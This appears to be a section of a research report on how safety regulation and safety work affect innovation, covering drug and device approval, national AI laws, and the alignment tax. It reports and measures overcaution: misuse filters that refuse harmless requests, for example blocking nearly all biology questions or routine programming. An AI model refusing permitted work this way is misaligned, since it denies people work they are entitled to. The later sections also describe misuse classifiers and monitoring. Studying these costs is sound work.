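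Safety rules were one of three British policies, and Thomas attributed a different effect to each. Under a scheme that began in 1957, the National Health Service (NHS) normally paid about what a drug sold for abroad, but it let companies charge more for a new treatment for three years to recover the cost of research done in Britain. This rewarded important discoveries more than minor ones. Stricter safety and efficacy requirements from 1964 made research more expensive, so companies that weren't good at it gave up. Public funding of medical science gave the remaining companies trained researchers and ideas. This explanation is plausible, but Britain and France differed in all three policies, so comparing the two countries can't show how much each policy contributed.

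*Techno-nationalism and capability development in the global pharmaceuticals industry, 1918–1970* (Godley, Buckley and Joseph, 2025) builds on Thomas's work but gives most of the credit to the price premium. The timing partly supports this view. Drug research spending in Britain rose from £2.8 million in 1953 to £9 million in 1961, before the new safety requirements existed. It then rose from £11 million in 1965 to £30 million in 1970, when both policies were in force. Some of that later increase may have been spent on meeting the safety requirements, because companies count clinical trials as research.

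At first the price premium mostly helped foreign companies, whose share of this spending grew from 10% to 39% by 1961. Several of them later cut back or left, and by 1970 British companies accounted for 80%. The gains lasted, and ten of the world's 35 top prescription drugs in 1995 had been discovered in Britain, more than in any other country. So British policy as a whole is one of the better examples of a lasting national advantage, but it combined a costly obligation with a buyer that paid generous prices.

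### The American law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without more evidence. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. The law also gave the FDA control over human trials and ended the automatic approval of drugs if the agency didn't object within 60 days.

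Far fewer new drugs then reached the American market, as data from Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, show:

| Period | New drugs | Their share of drug sales at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 5.5% |

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to it. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Grabowski and his co-authors pointed out that other things had changed too. The discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easiest opportunities, and thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. Advances in science would also have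 led companies to do more safety tests even if the law hadn't required them.

New drugs' share of sales fell about as fast as their number, which counts against the FDA's defence that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. If that were true, the remaining drugs should have kept most of the sales. Peltzman also found that experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after the law. But an official review of products approved before 1962 eventually rejected about 1,050 of some 3,400.

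Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to isolate the effect of the law. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. The true effect may have been larger, because Britain also tightened its rules in 1964.

American patients also waited longer for new drugs. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached Britain years before the United States, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". Until 1986 American companies generally couldn't export new drugs that the FDA hadn't approved, so some built factories abroad.

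Before his study of Britain and France, Thomas (1990) found in *Regulation and Firm Size* that FDA rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American companies, while the largest ones apparently benefited because their sales rose. This looks like the gain from raising rivals' costs, which large companies can get without becoming any better at research.

### A reputation that others could use

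The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gave a more favourable account in a 2010 history of the FDA, arguing that the agency's reputation for rigour gave it power far beyond its legal authority. Its three trial phases became the model for drug testing worldwide, and its approval influences foreign doctors and regulators. A calculation like Peltzman's, which counts the drugs Americans lost, leaves out the value of a trusted approval to a company selling abroad.

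Swiss and British companies with FDA approval receive this benefit too, much as Airbus benefited from an American aircraft certificate. American companies already led in drugs before the law, though it may have helped them keep that lead. Godley and colleagues report that American companies made 61% of the world's new patented drug discoveries between 1941 and 1963. They trace this lead to the wartime penicillin programme, in which the US government made companies share what they learned about production.

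The evidence that strict testing can benefit patients is better. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, which required less testing for approval. They found signs that buyers learned something useful about quality from the extra American testing. In their model, the American requirements were about right, given the tradeoff between this learning and the delay testing caused, while the EU would have gained from more testing.

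The drug lag did not last. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in 2024 it approved about two-thirds of its new drugs before any other country did. Companies still have to prove that their drugs work, so much of the delay must have come from a shortage of staff.

### The first developer through an AI assessment

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI software to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images. Its developer had spent years working out with the FDA what evidence it would need, and ran a trial with 900 patients. The FDA then required all such software to meet the conditions it had set for IDx-DR. In 2020 a competitor, EyeArt, won clearance by showing that it was equivalent to IDx-DR.

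First-of-a-kind devices on the route IDx-DR took wait a median of 372 days, against an official goal of 150, according to the website MedDeviceGuide, which cites a census of machine-learning devices. Approval doesn't guarantee sales. RAPS (2023), an association of regulatory professionals, reports that novel devices and diagnostics take a median of nearly six years after authorisation to get coverage from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. In Europe, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction to medical software and finds that a lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market.

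An assessment of general-purpose AI models would be more like device approval than drug approval, because nobody has settled what evidence would show that a model is safe. The first developer should therefore expect to pay extra. It would also have much less time to earn the money back, because the leading AI developers are only months apart, whereas a device pioneer has the market to itself for years. If the first review takes seven months longer than the second, a rival that applies six months later will reach the market first.

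Publishing guidance is the cheapest remedy, but it helps the pioneer only if it comes early. Stern recommends that regulators and companies meet long before the application to agree on criteria. The regulator could also publish a draft and revise it after the first few reviews, which would reduce the penalty for going first without giving the pioneer an advantage over rivals.

Waiving fees relieves little of a pioneer's burden, because most of that burden is delay. The FDA charges more than $500,000 to review a high-risk device and waives the fee for a small company's first application. The waiver covers less than a tenth of the $6.7 million that Stern estimates the delay costs a pioneer.

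Exclusivity can be worth far more. In the United States, makers of generic drugs generally have to wait five years before they can rely on the original company's trial data. The EU extends drug patents, but not device patents, to make up for time lost in approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a model in which a three-year extension for the riskiest devices would increase development for the European market by about 13%. However, longer patents would do little for an AI model that its developer replaces within a year. Stopping rivals from using the pioneer's safety methods would also make their models more dangerous.

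American pesticide law is a better precedent. After an initial period of exclusivity, a later applicant may rely on an earlier company's safety data if it offers to compensate that company. An AI regulator could likewise let followers use the pioneer's test methods immediately, provided they share the cost of developing them. Followers could not rely on most of the pioneer's results, however, because showing that one model is safe does little to show that another is.

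## How have the places that regulated AI first fared?

There are about three years of evidence on how regulation affects the AI industry, compared with decades of evidence on strict approval in aviation and medicine. China's rules on generative AI, which produces text and images, took effect in August 2023, and the most costly part of the EU's AI Act still doesn't apply.

| Place | Measure and start date | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
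|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| Britain | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 (AI Security Institute since 2025) | None: developers cooperate voluntarily | None |
| EU | AI Act, August 2024, in stages until 2028 | Avoid banned uses; test and document high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
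| California | SB 53, January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Label AI output; manage the risks of high-impact uses and the largest models | 30 million won (about €21,000) |

Britain is in the table for comparison, because it hired experts instead of passing a law.

### China regulated early and caught up

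Before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence opinion, a company must assess the service's security and register it with the national internet regulator. A February 2024 technical standard explains how to do the assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample from it. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it isn't supposed to answer, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

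Part of the burden was delay. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after it received approval. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

Chinese developers nearly caught up with American ones anyway. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that China produced 30 notable models in 2025, twice as many as the year before, and the United States produced 50. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 35 Chinese models and 59 American ones. Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. ITIF cites a RAND study that found Chinese models' share of the world market rose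 from 3% to 13% in the two months after R1's release.

This record is some evidence against the view that early regulation cripples an industry. ITIF writes that Chinese companies operate under "no comparable burden at home", but that is hard to reconcile with a rule that made Baidu wait for months.

China's progress doesn't support the Porter hypothesis either, because there is little sign that the rules caused it. Many of the tests concern political content, and learning to filter answers about politics doesn't make a model better at programming. The measures also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. American chatbots are mostly unavailable in China, so local developers compete there with rivals under the same rules. They also receive state funding. Private investors put only $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, but CIW's *China closes the AI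 model gap but trails the U.S.* reports that government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

US limits on exports of advanced chips may have done more than any other constraint to spur innovation in China, because they gave Chinese developers a strong reason to train models with less computing power. That would be a kind of Porter effect, but one caused by a foreign trade restriction rather than a safety obligation.

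Chinese approval also did little to build trust abroad. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app within two weeks of R1's release because of how the company handled personal data.

### What does the AI Act cost?

The EU's law covers far more than chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records, and make their systems accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

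Estimates of compliance costs for high-risk systems vary widely. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives €29,300 per system per year. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the estimate of up to 17% of a system's cost and cites another of up to €400,000. *AI Act Delay*, by the software company Electe, gives €193,000 to €330,000 upfront and €71,400 a year afterwards.

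Most of these figures come from a single study that the Commission ordered when the Act was still a draft, so they conflict less than they seem to. The study assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop. Since 17% of that is €28,900, the 17% and the €29,300 are almost certainly the same estimate. Electe's figures are for a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control how it develops its products. The highest start-up cost plus a year of upkeep is €401,400, which is probably the source of the €400,000 figure. But a company needs only one such system, however many AI products it sells, and makers of medical devices already have one.

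Actual spending has been much lower so far. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about their work on rules such as the AI Act and the GDPR, and 47% reported spending less than 10 hours a month on it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the wage of a mid-level compliance specialist at €36.50 an hour, so 10 hours a month would cost about €4,400 a year. The survey is tiny, though, and respondents expected to spend much more time once the Act fully applied.

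### The EU's retreat

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they began. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

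| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Some press reports from July 2026 still give August 2026 as the deadline. It remained the law until the 27th.

Companies had lobbied for more time, and the authorities weren't ready either. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, points to late technical standards and to member states that had not named their regulators. All 27 states had to name them by August 2025. About a year later, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only eight had told the Commission whom to contact, three of them provisionally. In many countries, a company that wanted to comply early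 would have had no regulator to consult.

Apart from the dates, the Omnibus changed fairly little. Companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Firms with up to 750 employees can use the simplified paperwork already available to smaller firms. Machinery makers will get their AI rules through a separate law. Some provisions made the Act stricter, including a ban on apps that create nude images of real people without their consent. White & Case concludes that the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work for high-risk systems.

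Changes to the Act have not satisfied its critics. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real". Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies and trade bodies find the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated.

The economic case for the Omnibus was also weak. In its working document, the Commission accepted that the accumulation of rules had sometimes hurt competitiveness, and estimated that its whole digital package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted the savings but not the costs. For example, the Commission proposed that companies which consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules should no longer have to register them.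 This would have saved each company €100, or €148,500 a year in total, but made it harder for regulators to find systems that weren't actually exempt.

### What happens to firms that had already paid?

The Commission wanted compliance to bring "a competitive advantage to responsible businesses", according to the working document. The delay instead put businesses that had prepared on time at a disadvantage. The Jacques Delors Centre notes that they may have spent money to meet the old deadline and may now have to spend more to adapt to the amended rules.

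Suppose a company set up a quality management system for August 2026 at the costs Electe gives. A rival that waits until December 2027 avoids 16 months of upkeep:

€71,400 × 16/12 = €95,200

The rival can also delay the much larger start-up cost until the standards are finished, which makes it less likely to build the wrong thing.

Some rivals may never have to comply. In April 2026, before the final vote, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) explained that the Act doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. (Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2030.) Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that hiring software, for example, could stay exempt indefinitely if it goes on sale before December 2027. Postponing the duties gives companies 16 more months to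 launch under this exemption. The exemption may matter less than it seems, because a developer that updates its software every few months will probably soon make a significant change.

Delay also shrinks the head start. In the invented example, a firm pays 30 to go first and gains an advantage worth 60 if rivals later face the same rule, assuming the advantage shrinks by 20% a year from that day. If rivals catch up at the same rate during a 16-month delay, the advantage is worth only about 45 when the rule binds them. To break even, the firm then needs a 67% chance that rivals will ever face the rule, up from 50%. The actual chance has presumably fallen, since a government that has postponed a rule once may do so again.

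Early compliance may still help with sales. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that business customers will keep asking suppliers for evidence of compliance whatever the legal date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reports that experts think early movers gain an advantage, but also that the proposed delay was slowing companies' spending on compliance. Banks should be among the customers who care most, yet Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, found them pleased to have more time. Their relief suggests they weren't in a hurry to have compliant suppliers, but it doesn't prove that they don't value them, because banks also have their own duties as users of high-risk AI systems.

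### Did European AI suffer?

Tomić and Dragičević provide the most direct test of whether the Act has held back innovation. They counted applications to the European Patent Office for core AI technologies, such as neural networks, and compared the yearly average for 2016–20 with 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. Applications rose by 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States. Patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which they used as a proxy for quality, rose by 126.7% in the EU and 104.9% in the United States.

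Tomić and Dragičević's result for AI looks better for the EU than their result for privacy patents after the GDPR, where the EU led only on the quality measure. They suggest that funding explains the difference. The EU paired the AI Act with subsidies for chips and research but gave privacy technology no comparable support. The study could not separate the effects of the subsidies from those of the rules because the two arrived so close together.

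The AI figures are weak evidence about the Act because developers had no duties under it in 2021 and AI patents were already growing fast. With such growth, any late year will be well above the average of the five years before it. If applications had grown by a steady 28% a year in the EU and 23% in the United States since 2016, the same comparison would give increases of 97.5% and 78.3%, almost exactly the published figures. Applications from the rest of the world grew by 102.3%, slightly more than the EU's.

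Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries whose AI patenting had matched the EU's before 2021. The United States made up half of it, with smaller shares from Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. After the proposal, AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU than in the synthetic one. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the exercise for each of the 11 other countries in the pool, as if that country had proposed the Act. The EU ranked seventh of the 12, for a p-value of 0.583 (7/12), which is far from significant. For the GDPR, the gap was −4.6 points, with a p-value of 0.25.

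But these tests could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even if the EU had ranked first. With 12 places to rank, the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083.

Product-market regulation explains an estimated 1.7% of the gap between EU and American research spending, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%, so such rules in general probably don't have a large effect on the gap. But the data end in 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force, so they can't show whether the Act does any harm.

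The study also challenges the idea that Europe's AI talent drains to America. In 2022, inventors living in the United States contributed the equivalent of 98.3 AI patents to EU applicants, while inventors living in the EU contributed 76.6 to American ones. But these figures count inventors by where they live, so they miss the emigration people worry about. A French researcher who moves to California and patents for Google counts as an American inventor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) provides better evidence that the drain has slowed. It found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017.

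Tomić and Dragičević's evidence counts against the claim that EU rules caused a collapse. European AI patents and research spending both kept growing. The share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI also rose, from about 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, though none of this growth shows that the rules helped.

### Capital, computing power and energy

Europe produces very few leading models. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* counts one notable French model in 2025, against five from South Korea. The AI Act can't explain much of this, because Europe was already far behind when the act's first duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

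Companies have nevertheless blamed EU law for particular decisions. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) mentions that Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta announced this in July 2024, before the AI Act was in force, and its main concern was whether the GDPR let it train models on Europeans' data.

Lack of investment is a more convincing explanation for the shortage of European models. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and American investment in generative AI exceeded that of China and Europe combined. Fragmented capital markets were also the largest factor in Tomić and Dragičević's estimates. Regulation could still contribute if it deters investors, as the GDPR apparently did.

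Europe's shortage of computing power results largely from its shortage of money. The United States has 5,427 data centres, according to The Next Web, and in 2025 it held about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers. European developers can rent American machines if they can raise the money.

Energy prices are probably less important for developers, though they matter for data centres. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That is a good reason to build data centres outside Europe, but a European company can still own a model trained in the United States.

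China complicates this account, since its developers came close to matching leading American models with little private capital and restricted access to chips. But they had state funding, a huge home market and many engineers. Europe also has many engineers, but neither a single large market for their products nor public investment on the Chinese scale.

### South Korea and California

The two newest laws have barely had time to affect anything. South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country was already doing well in AI, with the third-highest number of notable models in 2025 and the most AI patents per person in the world. In August 2025, the government also picked five teams to build national AI models with public support. If Korean AI keeps doing well, it will be as hard to separate the effects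 of the rules from those of the subsidies as it was with Danish wind turbines.

California already led the country in AI investment before SB 53 applied. Its companies attracted $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than three-quarters of the American total. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model above its computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish the framework they use to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, explain how they applied it. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

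These duties are cheap for companies that had already published such frameworks, and the revenue threshold spares start-ups the fixed costs that hurt small firms under the GDPR. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a more expensive bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. So if the state's developers continue to lead, that will be little evidence of how a costly obligation would have affected them.

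### Britain's bet on expertise

Britain's AI safety institute began with £100 million of public money, so taxpayers, rather than developers, bore most of the cost. Its technical staff, some of them hired from leading AI companies, test new models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements. With its American counterpart, it examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in 2024. It also published Inspect, a free set of tools for testing models. Several countries set up similar institutes. Britain gained this influence without imposing any duties on developers, and in less time than the EU has spent writing its technical standards.

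A commercial gain is much harder to find. Data Party THU counts one notable British model in 2025, the same number as France. (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to an American company.) Britain has no AI Act and still has few leading developers, which supports the view that Europe's weakness has other causes.

Tomić and Dragičević make a stronger claim, that Britain's experience is evidence against deregulation, because AI patents grew by 51% there and by 87% in the EU. But Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and the AI Act imposed no duties at the time, so British developers worked under much the same rules as those in the EU.

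The British institute is the closest thing AI has to Risø, the Danish centre whose engineers inspected early wind turbines. But Denmark required official approval before anyone could install a turbine, while AI developers can ignore the institute's findings or stop giving it access.

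## Does safety work make AI systems better products?

A developer can study whether safety work brings innovation offsets or only costs by testing the same model with and without a safety measure. The same question is harder to answer for a law, because nobody can observe a country's AI industry both with and without it.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, speed or money a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept this tax and reducing it. A safety obligation makes developers accept it. If Porter's argument holds for AI, an obligation should also reduce the tax, because developers who have to accept it will look for ways to make it smaller.

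### Measuring the tax

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research at the time, divided the tax into worse performance, the expense of development, and the delay before release. For performance, *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a new method of safety training, gives a formal definition:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

J is the model's score on reasoning tests, θ₀ is the model before safety training, and θ is the model after it. If the score falls from 63 to 56, Δ is −7 and the tax is 7 points. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax on reasoning.

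Computing cost works similarly. Suppose a developer has the model write two answers to every request and sends only the safer one. That doubles the computing cost, a tax of 100%. If the model writes four answers, but only for a tenth of requests, Leike put the tax at 40%. A reader pointed out that it is really 30%, because the other requests cost the same as before:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

A model can do well on both measures and still annoy its users by refusing harmless requests, so developers count those refusals separately.

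### How safety research produced a better chatbot

The best example of an innovation offset in AI is training on human preferences. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people which of two short clips looked better. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that continued text plausibly but often ignored the user's request.

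Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings.
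3. The main model answered 31,000 more prompts and adjusted itself to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model produced in the first step.

The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of one point it is about 73%.

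OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model that much smaller is also much cheaper to run. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

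Better prompting alone produced part of the gain. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written introduction with examples of instructions, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell to 71%, which was still a large improvement.

The method also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at first on tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step, though the model still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Customers evidently cared more about the gains. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what they used the models for.

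The commercial benefit of InstructGPT came from making the model do what its user wanted, which is only one part of making it safe. During training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm. The model usually did what users asked even if the result could be harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Teaching a model to refuse some users is another part of safety, and it affects the product differently. OpenAI also did the work by choice, so InstructGPT shows that safety research can pay for itself, but not that an obligation would have produced the same result.

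### Does learning to refuse make a model worse at reasoning?

The idea that safety reduces capability is older than chatbots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist deliberately misleading images. The survey defines the "safety tax" as a loss that safety training inevitably causes.

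In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, taught it to refuse after a short, fixed thought, while the other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning.

| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
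|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but erased all its gains from reasoning training. This is probably an extreme case. The safety training took about ten minutes on eight chips, and a dataset containing only short thoughts may have taught the model to stop thinking. The smaller loss from SafeChain is less certain than it looks, because one of the three tests has only 30 questions, and three more wrong answers there account for nearly half of the 7-point drop.

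Results for two other models show that safety gains aren't proportional to the capability lost. SafeChain lowered one model's score on a science test by 8 points, and the model gave slightly more harmful answers. The other, a DeepSeek model, lost only 1 point and became somewhat safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that this model lost less because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the style was similar to its own.

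Later work supports that explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites safety examples to resemble the model's way of reasoning before training on them. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than after ordinary safety training with one dataset and 21.2% better with another, with no loss of safety. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost. *SAVeR²* tries to avoid the loss by choosing examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for safe answers that a program can check. Much of the safety tax found in 2025 therefore seems to have come from crude methods, and the word "inevitably" was premature.

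This is roughly what Porter would have predicted, except that no law was needed. The gain is also smaller than the ones Porter described, because these methods mostly restore reasoning ability the model already had, whereas Dow Chemical's process became cheaper than it had been before the rule.

### What misuse filters cost

Developers also put filters, usually called classifiers, around a finished model to catch people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. These are smaller AI systems that read the conversation and can block an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters built by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

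The next version needed far less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. A light first check reuses calculations the model has already made while reading the request, and only suspicious conversations go on to a filter that needs more computation. On 100 million harmless requests, the new version would reduce mistaken refusals from roughly 380,000 to 50,000.

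Monitoring can be cheap for similar reasons. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation right after answering. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. Compared with a stronger and more expensive checker, it caught 94% of the high-priority cases while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. This safety measure also improves as the model becomes more capable.

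But the burden of safeguards on users rose again when models became more dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while only a small group of trusted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed. When a filter stops a request to Fable, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. This measure differs from the earlier 0.05% figure and includes requests that were rightly stopped, but it suggests a much heavier burden.

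The burden was very uneven. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An August update cut these interruptions by about 85%, which helped patients and doctors, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A new cybersecurity filter, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic had also doubled the staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Capability tests don't measure this diversion of staff.

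Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them isolates the safeguards' effect unusually well. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the September versions, paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks done by typing commands. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity filters, though the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

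Hiding a filter lets a developer make it narrower, because users can't easily probe a safeguard they don't know about. Anthropic initially hid its filters for requests about building advanced AI models, but after complaints it reversed that decision and called it "the wrong tradeoff", the programmer Simon Willison reported. If a hidden filter passes a request to a weaker model, customers may blame the product for the worse answer.

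The filters made the product worse if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model without them, because they lowered its score on that test by 5 points. But if Anthropic would otherwise have limited the model to vetted organisations, the filters let everybody else use it. A careful developer can reasonably count that wider access as a gain, but a less careful rival can release a similar model without filters and avoid the 5-point loss.

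### Finding bugs by proving there are none

Some safety work improves other people's software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, free collections of code that other programs use. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that this technique, called formal verification, had been "too expensive for almost everyone". Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

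The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program checked every step, so a mistaken proof would have failed.

A program with a bug can't be proved free of bugs, so attempting the proof can reveal the error. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), this approach exposed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including a dangerous one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files, and Claude prepared fixes. The demand for proof led to a search that found these errors, just as the audit revealed a chemical plant's unknown waste streams.

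The guarantees are narrow. They cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, on a simplified model of one type of computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out more generally that a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, so a calculator that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they are right about this. The proofs also don't show whether Claude itself is safe, because nobody knows how to write a specification for that. They mainly show that a capable model can make safety work on ordinary software much cheaper, and customers may well pay for that.

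### Which measures improve the product?

| Effect on the product | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improves it | Training on human preferences | People preferred a model less than a hundredth of the size |
| Improves it | Proving that software can't crash | Hundreds of bugs found and fixes prepared |
| Nearly neutral | Narrow, efficient misuse filters | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of harmless requests refused |
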